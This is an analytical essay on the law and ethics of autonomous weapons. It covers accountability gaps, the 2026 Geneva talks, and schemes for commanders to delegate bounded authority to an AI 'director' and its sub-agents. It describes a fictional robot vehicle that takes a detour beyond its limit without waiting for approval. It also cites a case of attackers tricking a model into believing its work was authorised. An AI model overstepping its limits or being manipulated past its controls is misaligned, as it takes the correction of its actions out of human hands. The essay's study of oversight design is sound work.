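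How much this matters depends on the size of the area and how long the search lasts. An officer who sends a drone to search one empty valley for ten minutes knows almost as much about what it may hit as a gun crew knows about its own targets, but an officer who sends it to search a province for a day knows very little. The legal argument therefore supports tight limits better than it supports a rule that someone must approve every shot. Part of the argument could weaken as software gets better at telling a launcher from a farm lorry.

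### Whether a machine may decide who dies

Some people would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, told Al Jazeera of "a fundamental ethical concern" about leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, according to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that collects press reports on the talks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross have called such weapons "morally repugnant".

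Supporters of this view argue that a soldier can recognise an enemy as a human being and hold fire even when the law permits the shot, whereas software that compares a shape and a heat signature with a stored profile does neither. They consider killing someone for fitting a pattern wrong in itself, whatever the software's error rate.

The argument from dignity is hard to weigh. A pilot who bombs a bunker does not consider the people inside as individuals either, and a soldier in a rage may look straight at a prisoner and shoot. If software did kill fewer bystanders, banning it for the sake of dignity would mean that more of them died. Defenders of the ban can reply that somebody at least decided to kill whoever was in that bunker, and could have decided otherwise. This reply is good when a drone picks out strangers in a street, but much weaker when it looks for missile launchers.

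Governments have so far kept the moral argument out of the draft treaty elements. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the UN's expert group dropped a reference to ethical considerations from its final report in September, one of several changes it made after Russia, the United States and others insisted on weaker wording.

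### Whether an AI can be a subordinate

Someone should also have to answer for an unlawful attack. The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains the best-known version. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not parties to the statute, but customary law includes a similar doctrine.

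To convict a military commander under Article 28, prosecutors must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction because the commander failed to control them properly. They must also show that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or were about to, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

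Suppose the commander of the example base orders an attack on the launcher lorries. One lorry moves, the AI director redirects a drone, and the drone kills 12 people in a farm lorry.

Parts of Article 28 fit this case quite well. Until the radio link fails, the commander arguably controls the AI director more completely than any human subordinate, because the duty officer can halt it from a console. If the commander had read test reports that described the same mistake, a court might find that the commander should have known the AI director would make it. The commander's distance could help the defence. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not allowed for the difficulties he faced in commanding troops from far away.

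The prosecution would probably fail on the requirement that "forces" committed a crime. The court can try only human beings, and unless the statute provides otherwise, its crimes require intent and knowledge. No court now recognises intent or knowledge in software. If the AI director has committed no crime, the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent or punish one. The duty to punish also hardly makes sense here, because commanders who learn of a massacre can hand soldiers over to prosecutors, but can at most switch the AI director off and send its records to the engineers.

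Legislators could create an offence that makes a commander liable whenever an AI does something that would be a crime if a soldier did it. This would help to prosecute an officer who ignored bad test results. But many war crimes depend on what the attacker meant to do. Killing civilians in a farm lorry is a crime if the attacker knew they were civilians, but may be an accident if the attacker took them for soldiers. To apply the offence in such cases, a court would have to invent an intention for the software.

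Campaigners do not want the law to treat machines as responsible agents. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, the Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed draft wording to the effect that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known form of the accountability argument in his paper *Killer Robots* (2007). He assumed that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asked who might be responsible when a weapon that learns and makes its own choices commits what would otherwise be a war crime.

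Sparrow asked who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses badly. If the programmers had warned the army that this might happen, he thought it unfair to blame them for choices they could neither predict nor control. He also thought it unfair to blame the officer who sent the weapon into battle, since the more autonomous it is, the less its choices are the officer's. Nor, in his view, could the machine be responsible, because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense. He concluded that using such weapons at all would be unethical.

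The usual reply is that the officer is responsible for a different act, that of sending the weapon. A soldier who buries a landmine in a playground can be convicted even though a landmine cannot be guilty of anything. If the base commander knew that the AI director mistook farm lorries for launchers and still sent the drones into a farming district, the commander knowingly took an unjustified risk with other people's lives. Punishing the commander for that risk avoids Sparrow's objection about fairness, because the commander chose to take it.

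The reply works better in ethics than in some courts. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. But the Rome Statute requires that someone who does not mean to cause a result at least know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and in 2009 a panel of International Criminal Court judges decided that this excludes recklessness. A commander who knew only that there was one chance in 30 of hitting a farm lorry would probably escape conviction at that court. A court-martial at home might still convict for dereliction of duty, a much lesser charge than a war crime.

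The state is also responsible under Additional Protocol I, which makes a party to a conflict answer for all acts of members of its armed forces and, where appropriate, pay compensation for violations. In general, this does not require proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind, and a government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming software its own officers used. However, victims may have trouble finding a court to hear their claims. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi crimes.

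The table applies these rules to the farm lorry, with four different explanations of how it came to be hit.

| What happened at the base | Command responsibility | Direct criminal liability | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer under the commander altered the AI so that it would kill farmers, and the commander ignored a warning | Yes, because a human subordinate committed the crime | The engineer | Yes |
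| The commander knew that the AI would attack every lorry in a farming district | No | The commander, probably even at the International Criminal Court | Yes |
| The commander knew that the AI mistook one farm lorry in 30 for a launcher | No | The commander, in courts that accept recklessness | Probably |
| The AI had passed every test, and nobody can reconstruct why it chose the lorry | No | Probably nobody | Only if the precautions fell short of what the law requires |

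Only the last row shows the gap that Sparrow described. In the other cases a person made a culpable decision, although Article 28 is usually the wrong way to hold that person responsible. The last case might not be unlawful, since some honest mistakes do not violate the law of war. Armies already accept that a faulty part may send a missile off course without anyone going to prison. Sparrow's premise is stricter than the law, and readers who think compensation from the state is enough will find the gap easier to accept.

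Still, the last case will probably become more common as commanders give capable software longer and less predictable tasks. Better records would help investigators tell a reckless deployment from an accident. But Human Rights Watch found that the expert group's final report also dropped its references to traceability and explainability.

If a person had to approve each strike, there would at least be an officer who had approved the one on the farm lorry. That improves accountability only if the officer had enough time and information to refuse. Otherwise, the officer might approve the software's choice out of automation bias and then take the blame for it.

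### The exception for missile defences

Most people who hold this view accept automatic defences against missiles, because officers could not approve every interceptor during a large attack. The exception also fits their arguments fairly well. A missile is plainly a military target with nobody aboard whose life could be spared, the crew can judge beforehand where the debris may fall, and the officer who switched the system on can be held responsible for that decision.

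Calling the system defensive does not by itself justify the exception. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the same duties apply to an interceptor and a strike drone. ABC Color counts air and missile defences among autonomous weapons. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will reports in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that France wanted a wide definition at the expert group's session in September 2025. Several delegations added that a separate section would set out which of the covered systems to prohibit. A treaty along these lines could cover the example base's interceptors and still permit them, with limits on where and how long they operate.

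The exception becomes harder to defend when the target has a crew. The Red Cross distinguishes weapons that target people from weapons that target objects, and a bomber counts as an object. Its crew would still die because a radar track matched a profile, which the moral argument condemns. The launcher lorries have drivers too, and the Red Cross limits might allow an autonomous drone to destroy the lorries in an empty desert.

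The treaty on landmines draws a similar line by banning mines that a person sets off but not most anti-vehicle mines. There are practical reasons for this, since vehicles are easier to identify than people and civilians on foot are easy to kill by mistake. But these reasons concern error and do not show that a pilot has less dignity than an infantryman. A more consistent rule would let the base fire automatically only at objects with nobody aboard and require an officer to decide on crewed aircraft. That would increase the risk of a hostile jet getting through while the officer decided.

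The Red Cross and the Pentagon are closer on fixed defences than their public dispute suggests. Like the Red Cross's proposed limits, the American exemption from senior review covers only supervised weapons that fire at equipment. They disagree about perimeter guns that select soldiers as targets without a human decision, which the Red Cross would prohibit and the Pentagon could approve after a review. They also disagree about how freely a strike force may search for targets, and whether any of these limits should be binding law.

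### The Geneva review conference of November 2026

Governments have argued about this since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The expert group finished three years of work early on 5 September with a set of elements for "an instrument", an agreement whose legal status it left open. The elements define lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that legal compliance requires human control and judgment, and restrict weapons that cannot comply with the law. They do not establish the campaigners' standard. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which gives armies more discretion than a demand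 for meaningful control.

Such a treaty would also leave out much military AI. At the example base, an AI that only recommended targets to an officer would fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Most drone casualties today might also come from weapons outside that definition. Drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, but only some of those strikes involved even semi-autonomous drones.

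Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International and other campaigners called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, proposed allowing two years to negotiate one. The United States, in a working paper of 4 November, suggested five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. Banner and Backbone took the last two details from Reuters and Newsweek.

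The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years, with a target date of 2028. Thoeni told reporters that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

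Governments had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they gave the expert group a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In the 2023 mandate, they asked for elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The experts now have to produce the instrument itself, which is progress, but no government has promised to make the instrument law.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November, Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates sought wording everyone could accept. The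 United States holds that existing law is enough, and Israel also opposed a binding result.

China's position was less definite. At the September meeting it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and a mandate everyone could accept. Britain spoke of preserving consensus, and the Guardian later listed it with Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement.

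Press accounts conflict over France and Germany. The Guardian put both on that same list, but NPR had counted them at the start of the week among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable to agree binding rules. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an aggregator's report and a weak source, describes France as seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. If so, reporters could reasonably have put France in either camp, but this would not explain the disagreement about Germany.

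Estimates of support for a treaty also vary, partly because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured opening negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. By November, the press was reporting that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The Red Cross cites the 163 states that backed a General Assembly committee's resolution in October, but voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty does.

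Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without the states that object. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recommended this after the previous review conference failed, and cited the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, which might not include the main makers of autonomous weapons, but it could still influence the others. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but NPR noted that over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stocks. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason.

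## The view that commanders should set limits and machines act within them

Senior officers do not approve every act of the people under them. A brigade commander may order a captain to hold a bridge until noon and let the captain decide where to put the machine guns. Some military researchers think that a capable machine should receive its orders in a similar way. An officer would set the purpose and limits of a mission beforehand, and the machine could choose targets within those limits without an officer approving each one.

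### Mission command

Supporters of this view would model orders to machines on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army of the 19th century. Under NATO's definition, it combines "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, Prussian generals developed it mainly because new technology had made battles too fast and too spread out for anyone to direct from the centre. Supporters would extend it to machines for a similar reason, since drones may fly out of radio contact and software can act faster than an officer can review what it does.

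The most important part of such an order is the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine describes as a concise statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state. Suppose the enemy ignores the bridge and crosses at a ford two kilometres upstream. A captain who knows the purpose was to keep tanks out of the town will send some of the guns to the ford. Soldiers call this disciplined initiative, because the captain departs from the plan but still serves the commander's intent.

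### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would replace the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control with one based on mission command. They think the control standard assumes machines with little autonomy and encourages officers to micromanage them. Constant supervision also needs a constant radio link, which the enemy can try to jam. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who took the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record their wishes about treatment in case they cannot express them later.

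Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional robot vehicle. A wounded soldier needs surgery, but enemy anti-aircraft weapons nearby rule out evacuation by air. The vehicle offers the commander three routes to the field hospital: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow one that is well hidden. The commander chooses the partly covered route and prioritizes concealment over speed. The vehicle must report at once if it becomes more exposed to detection than normal limits allow. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

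Dry weather has left the track dusty, so the vehicle slows down to avoid raising a visible cloud. This adds 2 or 3 percent to the journey, which is within the limit, so the vehicle only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

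Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as mission command working properly, since the vehicle put the mission's purpose above a limit that no longer fitted the situation. That is easy to accept when a machine is carrying a casualty to hospital, but a strike drone following the same reasoning might attack something outside its limits because it could not reach anyone who would have forbidden the attack.

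The story also shows that even a short order is hard to write clearly. The commander told the vehicle to "notify me with a recommendation" about a long detour. That could mean that the vehicle must wait for permission or only that it must send a message. The paper treats the 5 percent as a limit on the vehicle's authority, but software that followed the words literally might send the message and proceed without waiting.

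### Approval that comes too late

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, give another reason for setting limits early. They call the usual rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a person is asked for approval, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets.

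At the example base, the AI director might send ten drones to the north end of a valley and then request an officer's approval to attack a lorry there. The officer can refuse, but if the most dangerous lorry is at the south end, it is too late to choose to attack that one first, because no drone can reach it in time. Requiring the officer's approval for every earlier step would restore that choice but lose most of the machine's speed. Annett and Giordano would therefore build the commander's preferences into the software before the mission.

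They call their model synthesized command and control, or SYNTHComm, and describe it with mathematics borrowed from signal processing. *A(f)* represents the machine's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies. The low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, and the high ones for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, *W(f)*, strengthens or weakens each part, much as an equaliser adjusts the bass and treble of a recording. The simplest reading is

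*S(f) = W(f) × A(f)*

where *S(f)* is what the machine actually does. If *W* is 1 at low frequencies and 0.2 at high ones, the machine keeps its long-term aims and reacts only weakly to sudden changes.

It is hard to see how this would work as a limit on force. A weighting by frequency would treat a drone that swerves away from an ambulance the same as one that swerves towards it, because both are reacting quickly. The article defines *S(f)* as the machine's behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in the caption to its diagram, and it reports no test.

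Annett and Giordano have changed their position on human approval. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they wanted immediate human approval whenever a machine designated or engaged a target, and accepted the delay. In *Losing the Loop* (April 2026), they required human checkpoints only at set thresholds of escalation, with more human involvement when the risk was high. The May article mentions no checkpoints. Their argument about timing does not require dropping checkpoints, because a commander can set limits for the machine beforehand and still require it to refer hard cases to a human.

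### A delegation for the base's drones

The table shows how the commander of the example base might delegate the attack on the lorries to the AI director. All the figures are invented.

| Term | The base commander's order |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent the lorries that fired on the base from firing again before dawn |
| Targets | Missile-launching lorries of the type seen tonight, if two kinds of sensor have confirmed the type in the past five minutes |
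| Area | A stretch of the valley 12 kilometres by 8, except within 500 metres of the village |
| Start and expiry | 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. |
| Weapons | At most 12 drones in all, and at most two for each lorry |
| Civilian harm | No attack if anyone who may be a civilian is within 80 metres; after any suspected civilian casualty, no further attacks without a new order |
| When to ask | If the type of lorry is uncertain, or if anyone reports civilians or friendly troops in the area, ask the duty officer and do not attack without an answer |
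| When to abort | If any condition fails before impact, turn the drone away |
| Who may widen the limits | The base commander or the higher headquarters |
| Who may narrow them or stop the mission | The base commander, the higher headquarters or the duty officer |

Since the order names only a type of lorry, the drones would first need the senior review that the American directive requires.

Software can check most of these terms if someone writes them precisely enough. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a mission plan in which a planner pairs paragraphs of an ordinary operation order with rules that software can apply. Each rule gives a condition, what the rule permits or forbids, and whom the machine must notify. They compare the person who approves the rules to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. It is fair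 to attribute a trade to the investor even if it goes through while the investor is asleep.

Giving the AI director a copy of the terms would not be enough to enforce them. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of military AI, points out in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an enemy who can influence what an AI reads can sometimes make it treat a forbidden act as allowed. In a cyberattack that an AI company disclosed in November 2025, the attackers tricked a model into treating its work as part of an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli would put the final check outside the AI, at the point of action, preferably in hardware that the AI does not control.

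At the base, this separate check would sit between the AI director and the launchers, with a copy on each drone. It would only need to compare each proposed attack with the commander's terms, not follow the director's reasoning. But it would need its own information about the target. If it relied on the director's identification, it would approve an attack on a tractor that the director had mistaken for a launcher.

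### Three cases

At 2:58 a.m., a drone finds a lorry on a gravel road with its launch rails raised. The camera and the radar both match it to the right type, and nobody is outside it. The mission has used three drones so far. The AI director proposes sending two more, the separate check confirms that the attack meets every term, and the drones attack. The duty officer could have stopped them but did not have to approve anything.

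The commander had decided at 2 a.m. that any such lorry was worth attacking, even one that had fired all its missiles. This was fairly easy to decide because the order ruled out attacks that seemed likely to harm civilians. If it had allowed up to two civilian deaths for each lorry, the commander would have had to decide in advance that destroying an empty lorry justified two deaths, or require the machine to tell empty lorries from full ones.

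The second lorry, at 3:05, is under trees beside a barn. On camera it appears to be a launcher, but the radar cannot confirm this through the branches, and two people are standing nearby. Oktenli's proposal gives the machine four options: act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort. The AI director has no authority to act here. It can move a drone for a better view, since this is easily reversed, and then it sends the pictures to the duty officer and holds.

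The duty officer recognises launch rails under a tarpaulin and confirms the type. The drone still cannot attack, because the two people are within 80 metres and only the base commander or the higher headquarters can shorten that distance. While the duty officer is trying to wake the commander, the lorry drives into the village. It may fire on the base again in an hour. Anyone who favours strict limits has to accept that some targets will escape like this. Oktenli accepts it, at least for irreversible attacks, and wants the machine to abort when authorisation does not arrive in time.

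At 3:20, a colonel from a neighbouring brigade orders the AI director to attack a bridge three kilometres outside the area. The colonel outranks the duty officer but has no authority over this mission. The colonel's credentials do not include the power to widen the limits, so the software rejects the order and alerts the duty officer.

Ten minutes later the colonel sends another message, saying that scouts from the neighbouring brigade have entered the valley and the drones must stop. The colonel has no authority to stop them either, but a report of friendly troops is one of the conditions under which the AI director must consult a human, so it holds every attack while the duty officer investigates. An order from the wrong person may contain urgent and accurate information, and discarding the whole message could get the scouts killed. The enemy could also send false reports to halt attacks,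 so the duty officer needs to be able to trace a message quickly.

The check on authority establishes only who gave an order, so the software would accept the change if the base commander foolishly reduced the 80 metres to 10. Blycha and colleagues suggest requiring two officers, such as the commander and a legal officer, to approve certain kinds of attack through separate systems. This would guard against a foolish commander and a stolen password, but approval would take longer.

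### When one AI agent directs others

The AI director may divide the work among other AI agents. Suppose it puts one in charge of the northern half of the valley, another in charge of the southern half, and a third in charge of assessing damage. The commander delegated authority to the director and does not know that the other three exist.

An old legal rule for human agents is *delegatus non potest delegare*, or "a delegate may not delegate". Under the common law, agents can pass on their authority only with the express or implied permission of the person they act for, though they can hand over purely mechanical tasks without it. Even with permission, they cannot pass on authority they do not have. The rule protects people who chose an agent for that agent's judgment. Blycha and colleagues note that it does not strictly apply to AI, because the law does not recognise an AI system as an agent.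 They think the reason for the rule may be even stronger for AI, since software can create subordinates faster than anyone can review them.

They propose that each new AI agent should receive a delegated credential, a digital pass that shows who granted its authority and what that authority covers. A "permission ceiling" prevents the pass from covering more than its creator's pass does. In symbols, if *C* is what the commander may order, *D* what the director may do and *N* what the northern agent may do, then

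*N ⊆ D ⊆ C*

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The northern agent cannot attack after 4 a.m. or outside the valley, because the director cannot.

This rule is not enough for anything that the agents use up. The director may use 12 drones. If it let the northern and southern agents use 12 each, neither would have more authority than the director, but together they could launch 24. The software must also enforce a total:

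*northern drones + southern drones + drones held by the director ≤ 12*

Blycha and colleagues include such totals in their design. The third agent should get no drones. If it concludes that an attack missed, it can report this, but an agent that still has drones must propose the second attack and put it through the same check as the first.

Totals do not capture every harm that builds up gradually. Oktenli warns that actions which look acceptable individually can cause serious harm together. For example, attacks on four lorries might each meet the commander's terms but leave wrecks blocking every road out of a village, so that ambulances cannot get in. He proposes requiring more human involvement when the stakes are higher, but this helps only if the software detects the stakes of the fourth attack, which looks just like the other three.

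The agents also need someone to answer their questions. Blycha and colleagues would forbid an AI agent to approve requests from agents it created, so the southern agent would send its questions about a lorry to the duty officer instead of the director. If ten agents each sent a question within four minutes, the officer would have 24 seconds to answer each question. The proposed remedy is to cap the number of questions and reduce the agents' authority when they exceed the cap. The base would then attack fewer lorries, but the officer would have time to look at the pictures.

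If the commander withdraws the director's credential, the agents under the director lose theirs as soon as the message reaches them. A drone out of radio contact would keep its authority until 4 a.m., which is a good reason to set an early expiry. An AI agent that someone creates outside the system has no credential, so a launcher that checks credentials will refuse its orders. The base would have to fit this check to every launcher and drone, because any without it may obey such an agent.

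### What exists and what is only a proposal

Some of the necessary technology is already in civilian use. Companies give AI agents digital credentials, and in September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a platform that confines each agent to a sealed-off part of a computer and can quarantine one that tries to leave. Blycha and colleagues object that such tools control what an agent can reach but do not establish whose legal authority it acts under. Australia's defence department already requires that an identifiable officer be accountable for each function that uses AI and that officers document each delegation.

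None of the four proposals reports a trial on a weapon. Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional vehicle. Blycha and colleagues use a fictional search-and-rescue drone to show how a chip could enforce a mission plan when the drone is out of radio contact. They acknowledge that their claims about preventing failures still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without their system, but have not published the results. Oktenli describes requirements that could be checked on a test range, but gives no test results.

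Some of the commander's terms would be much easier to enforce than others. A clock and a counter can enforce the expiry and the number of drones almost perfectly. The area is harder, because enemies can jam or falsify satellite navigation signals. The rules about target types and civilians depend on software recognising what its sensors detect, which is where the worst mistakes are likely to happen. The most reliable limits therefore restrict how much damage a mistake can do without making the mistake less likely. If the AI director confused farm lorries with launchers, it could destroy at most 12 of them before 4 a.m. (Whether an AI director would try to get around its limits is a separate question.)

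### What a short order leaves out

The main objection to treating machines as subordinates is that mission command relies on what officers understand without being told. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes the American air force colonel John Boyd, who thought the secret of the German system lay in "what's unstated or not communicated to one another". A captain and a brigade commander have attended the same schools, studied the same battles and perhaps served together for years, so the commander can say "stop those lorries" without having to forbid setting fire to a forest to do it.

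The delegation in the table does not mention fire, and the AI director may need to be told about that risk. In a dry summer, a drone could hit a lorry full of rocket fuel at the edge of a pine wood, more than 500 metres from the village and with nobody nearby. The attack would meet every term of the delegation, but the fire could still reach the village. Blycha and colleagues concede that clauses written in advance can omit something important. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system pursuing a goal will often push whatever its designers left out to an extreme.

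Researchers disagree about how well machines can understand a commander's intent. In September 2025, Annett and Giordano wrote that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately. In 2020, R. J. Bunker answered "yes and no" when assessing whether machines could meet the principles of shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues changed all four answers to a qualified or outright "yes", but agreed with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply to machines.

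That change deserves some caution. They base it partly on recent advances in AI and partly on their own story, in which the vehicle understands the commander because they wrote it that way. They also say that researchers have not yet measured or even defined a machine's side of shared understanding, and they warn that soldiers may see more in a machine than is there. If a supply vehicle always follows the platoon sergeant, soldiers may think it has grown attached to the sergeant, when a quirk in its programming steers it toward a familiar beacon.

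Supporters can reply that commanders can give machines long, detailed orders. An experienced captain would feel insulted to receive ten conditions and a map of forbidden zones with every task, but software can take a hundred conditions. Engineers can also test software in ways that nobody could test a captain, such as running it through thousands of simulated versions of the same valley. If it made no wrongful attack in 3,000 independent trials, they could be 95 percent confident that its true error rate was below one in 1,000. Human subordinates also misunderstand orders, and some deliberately break the law.

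Testing works only if the trials resemble the mission. An enemy who learns that the drones ignore lorries near people will park lorries beside people, and one who learns how the software identifies a launcher may disguise a school bus as one. A model update can also make old results unreliable. The reply is therefore quite strong for a short attack on one kind of vehicle in a valley the base has watched for months, but weak for a week-long campaign in unfamiliar country.

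Tighter limits also make the arrangement less like mission command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* argues that subordinates must be free to decide as well as to execute, since even Russia's rigid system leaves execution to them. An AI director with 12 drones, one type of target and two hours has little freedom to decide. This arrangement is much closer to the Red Cross's proposal. The two views differ mainly over whether an operator must be able to intervene throughout the mission and how far commanders may loosen the limits as the software improves.

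Responsibility is easier to trace if an officer has written the limits down. After a wrongful attack, investigators could find out who chose the 80 metres and what that person knew. This would be harder if the distance came from a default setting or a weighting function that an engineer adjusted a year earlier. Annett and Giordano warn that, when machines select and carry out actions within a set mission, responsibility can spread across everyone who designed, approved and used the system. A commander can read the table above in a minute and sign it, but probably could not judge the values of *W(f)*.

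## The view that speed and lost communications require full autonomy

Even when a commander sets limits in advance, someone must be available to decide the cases they don't cover. The AI director in the valley had to refer doubtful lorries to the duty officer, but it would get no reply if a missile had destroyed the operations room. The drones would then leave every doubtful lorry alone, and after 4 a.m. they would do nothing. Some strategists therefore want at least part of a force to be able to fight with a human out of the loop.

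### The case for a force that needs no permission

Supporters of full autonomy argue that the enemy can always send more missiles, but an officer who already has only six seconds to approve each shot cannot work much faster. Adding officers and consoles would help for a while, but cheap drones are easier to replace than trained crews. American planners included the argument from speed in their April 2026 targeting doctrine.

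The radio link is another weakness. An enemy that could never find and destroy 60 drones might still jam the channel that carries their orders. If the drones cannot attack without permission, a single transmitter could stop them all from attacking. Supporters also doubt that both sides would accept the same restraint. If only one army's weapons must wait for approval, they argue, that army will lose every exchange decided in seconds, and its own soldiers will suffer as a result.

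The last argument is that full autonomy helps deter a first strike. If the drones cannot fly without the base commander's order, the enemy's easiest way to defeat them is to kill the commander, which gives it a reason to attack first in a crisis. Killing the commander would gain it nothing if the drones would attack anyway. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons in their 2019 article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They feared that new missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and get the order out, so they proposed an AI-based system that would carry out responses chosen beforehand.

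Speed is a good reason to let machines decide, but it matters most when defending the base against incoming missiles, and an officer may still be able to switch that defence off. Losing the link to headquarters is a reason to let someone nearer the fighting decide, who could be a captain rather than a machine. The case for a machine acting entirely alone is strongest when a decision must come within seconds and no authorised person is in contact.

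### Always and never

Nuclear planners have faced this problem since the 1950s. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma and told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it lies at the heart of nuclear command (Feaver 2017). According to the defence magazine War on the Rocks, the dilemma is that weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital stops a rogue colonel from firing, but it also prevents loyal officers from firing after the capital has been destroyed.

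Suppose two officers share the authority to launch. In a real attack, each has a 90 percent chance of being reachable and giving the order. In a false alarm, each has a 1 percent chance of giving it by mistake. If their chances are independent, the rule for combining their votes has these effects:

| Rule | Force acts in a real attack | Force acts on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both officers must agree | 81% | 0.01% |
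| Either officer may give the order | 99% | About 2% |

The looser rule cuts the chance of failing in a real attack from 19 percent to 1 percent, but makes a mistaken launch about 200 times as likely. Better radios or training could lower both risks, but with the same people and equipment, changing the rule to lower one risk raises the other.

Feaver also distinguished assertive control, in which top leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, from delegative control, in which they pass it down to commanders in the field. Narang (2020), a study of smaller nuclear powers, observes that some states cannot risk having a force that fails when they most need it, and may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds. A government could hold the codes centrally in peacetime and release them once it expected an attack.

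Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis raises the chance of unintended escalation, even if neither side formally crosses a red line.

The example base is already somewhat delegative from the higher headquarters' point of view, because the base commander can launch the drones without asking. An AI adviser would not change that. A supervised controller would receive authority over the interceptors, but the duty officer could take it back. An AI that becomes acting commander when communications are lost would fit the kind of arrangement Narang describes, which is assertive in normal times and delegative in a crisis.

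Software also fits the scheme awkwardly. Headquarters accepts that a captain given authority may judge the situation differently, but it can fix a program's rules for every case in advance. The leaders then have more say over what the force will do, but they can't change those rules later. During the Cold War, the United States prepared for the loss of its leaders by trusting generals, while the Soviet Union relied much more on machinery.

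### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. On 22 May 1957 he authorised wider rules for emergencies in which there was no time, or no way, to reach the president. Officials then took about three years to turn the authorisation into instructions for commanders. Burr (2001) published much of the text in a collection for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

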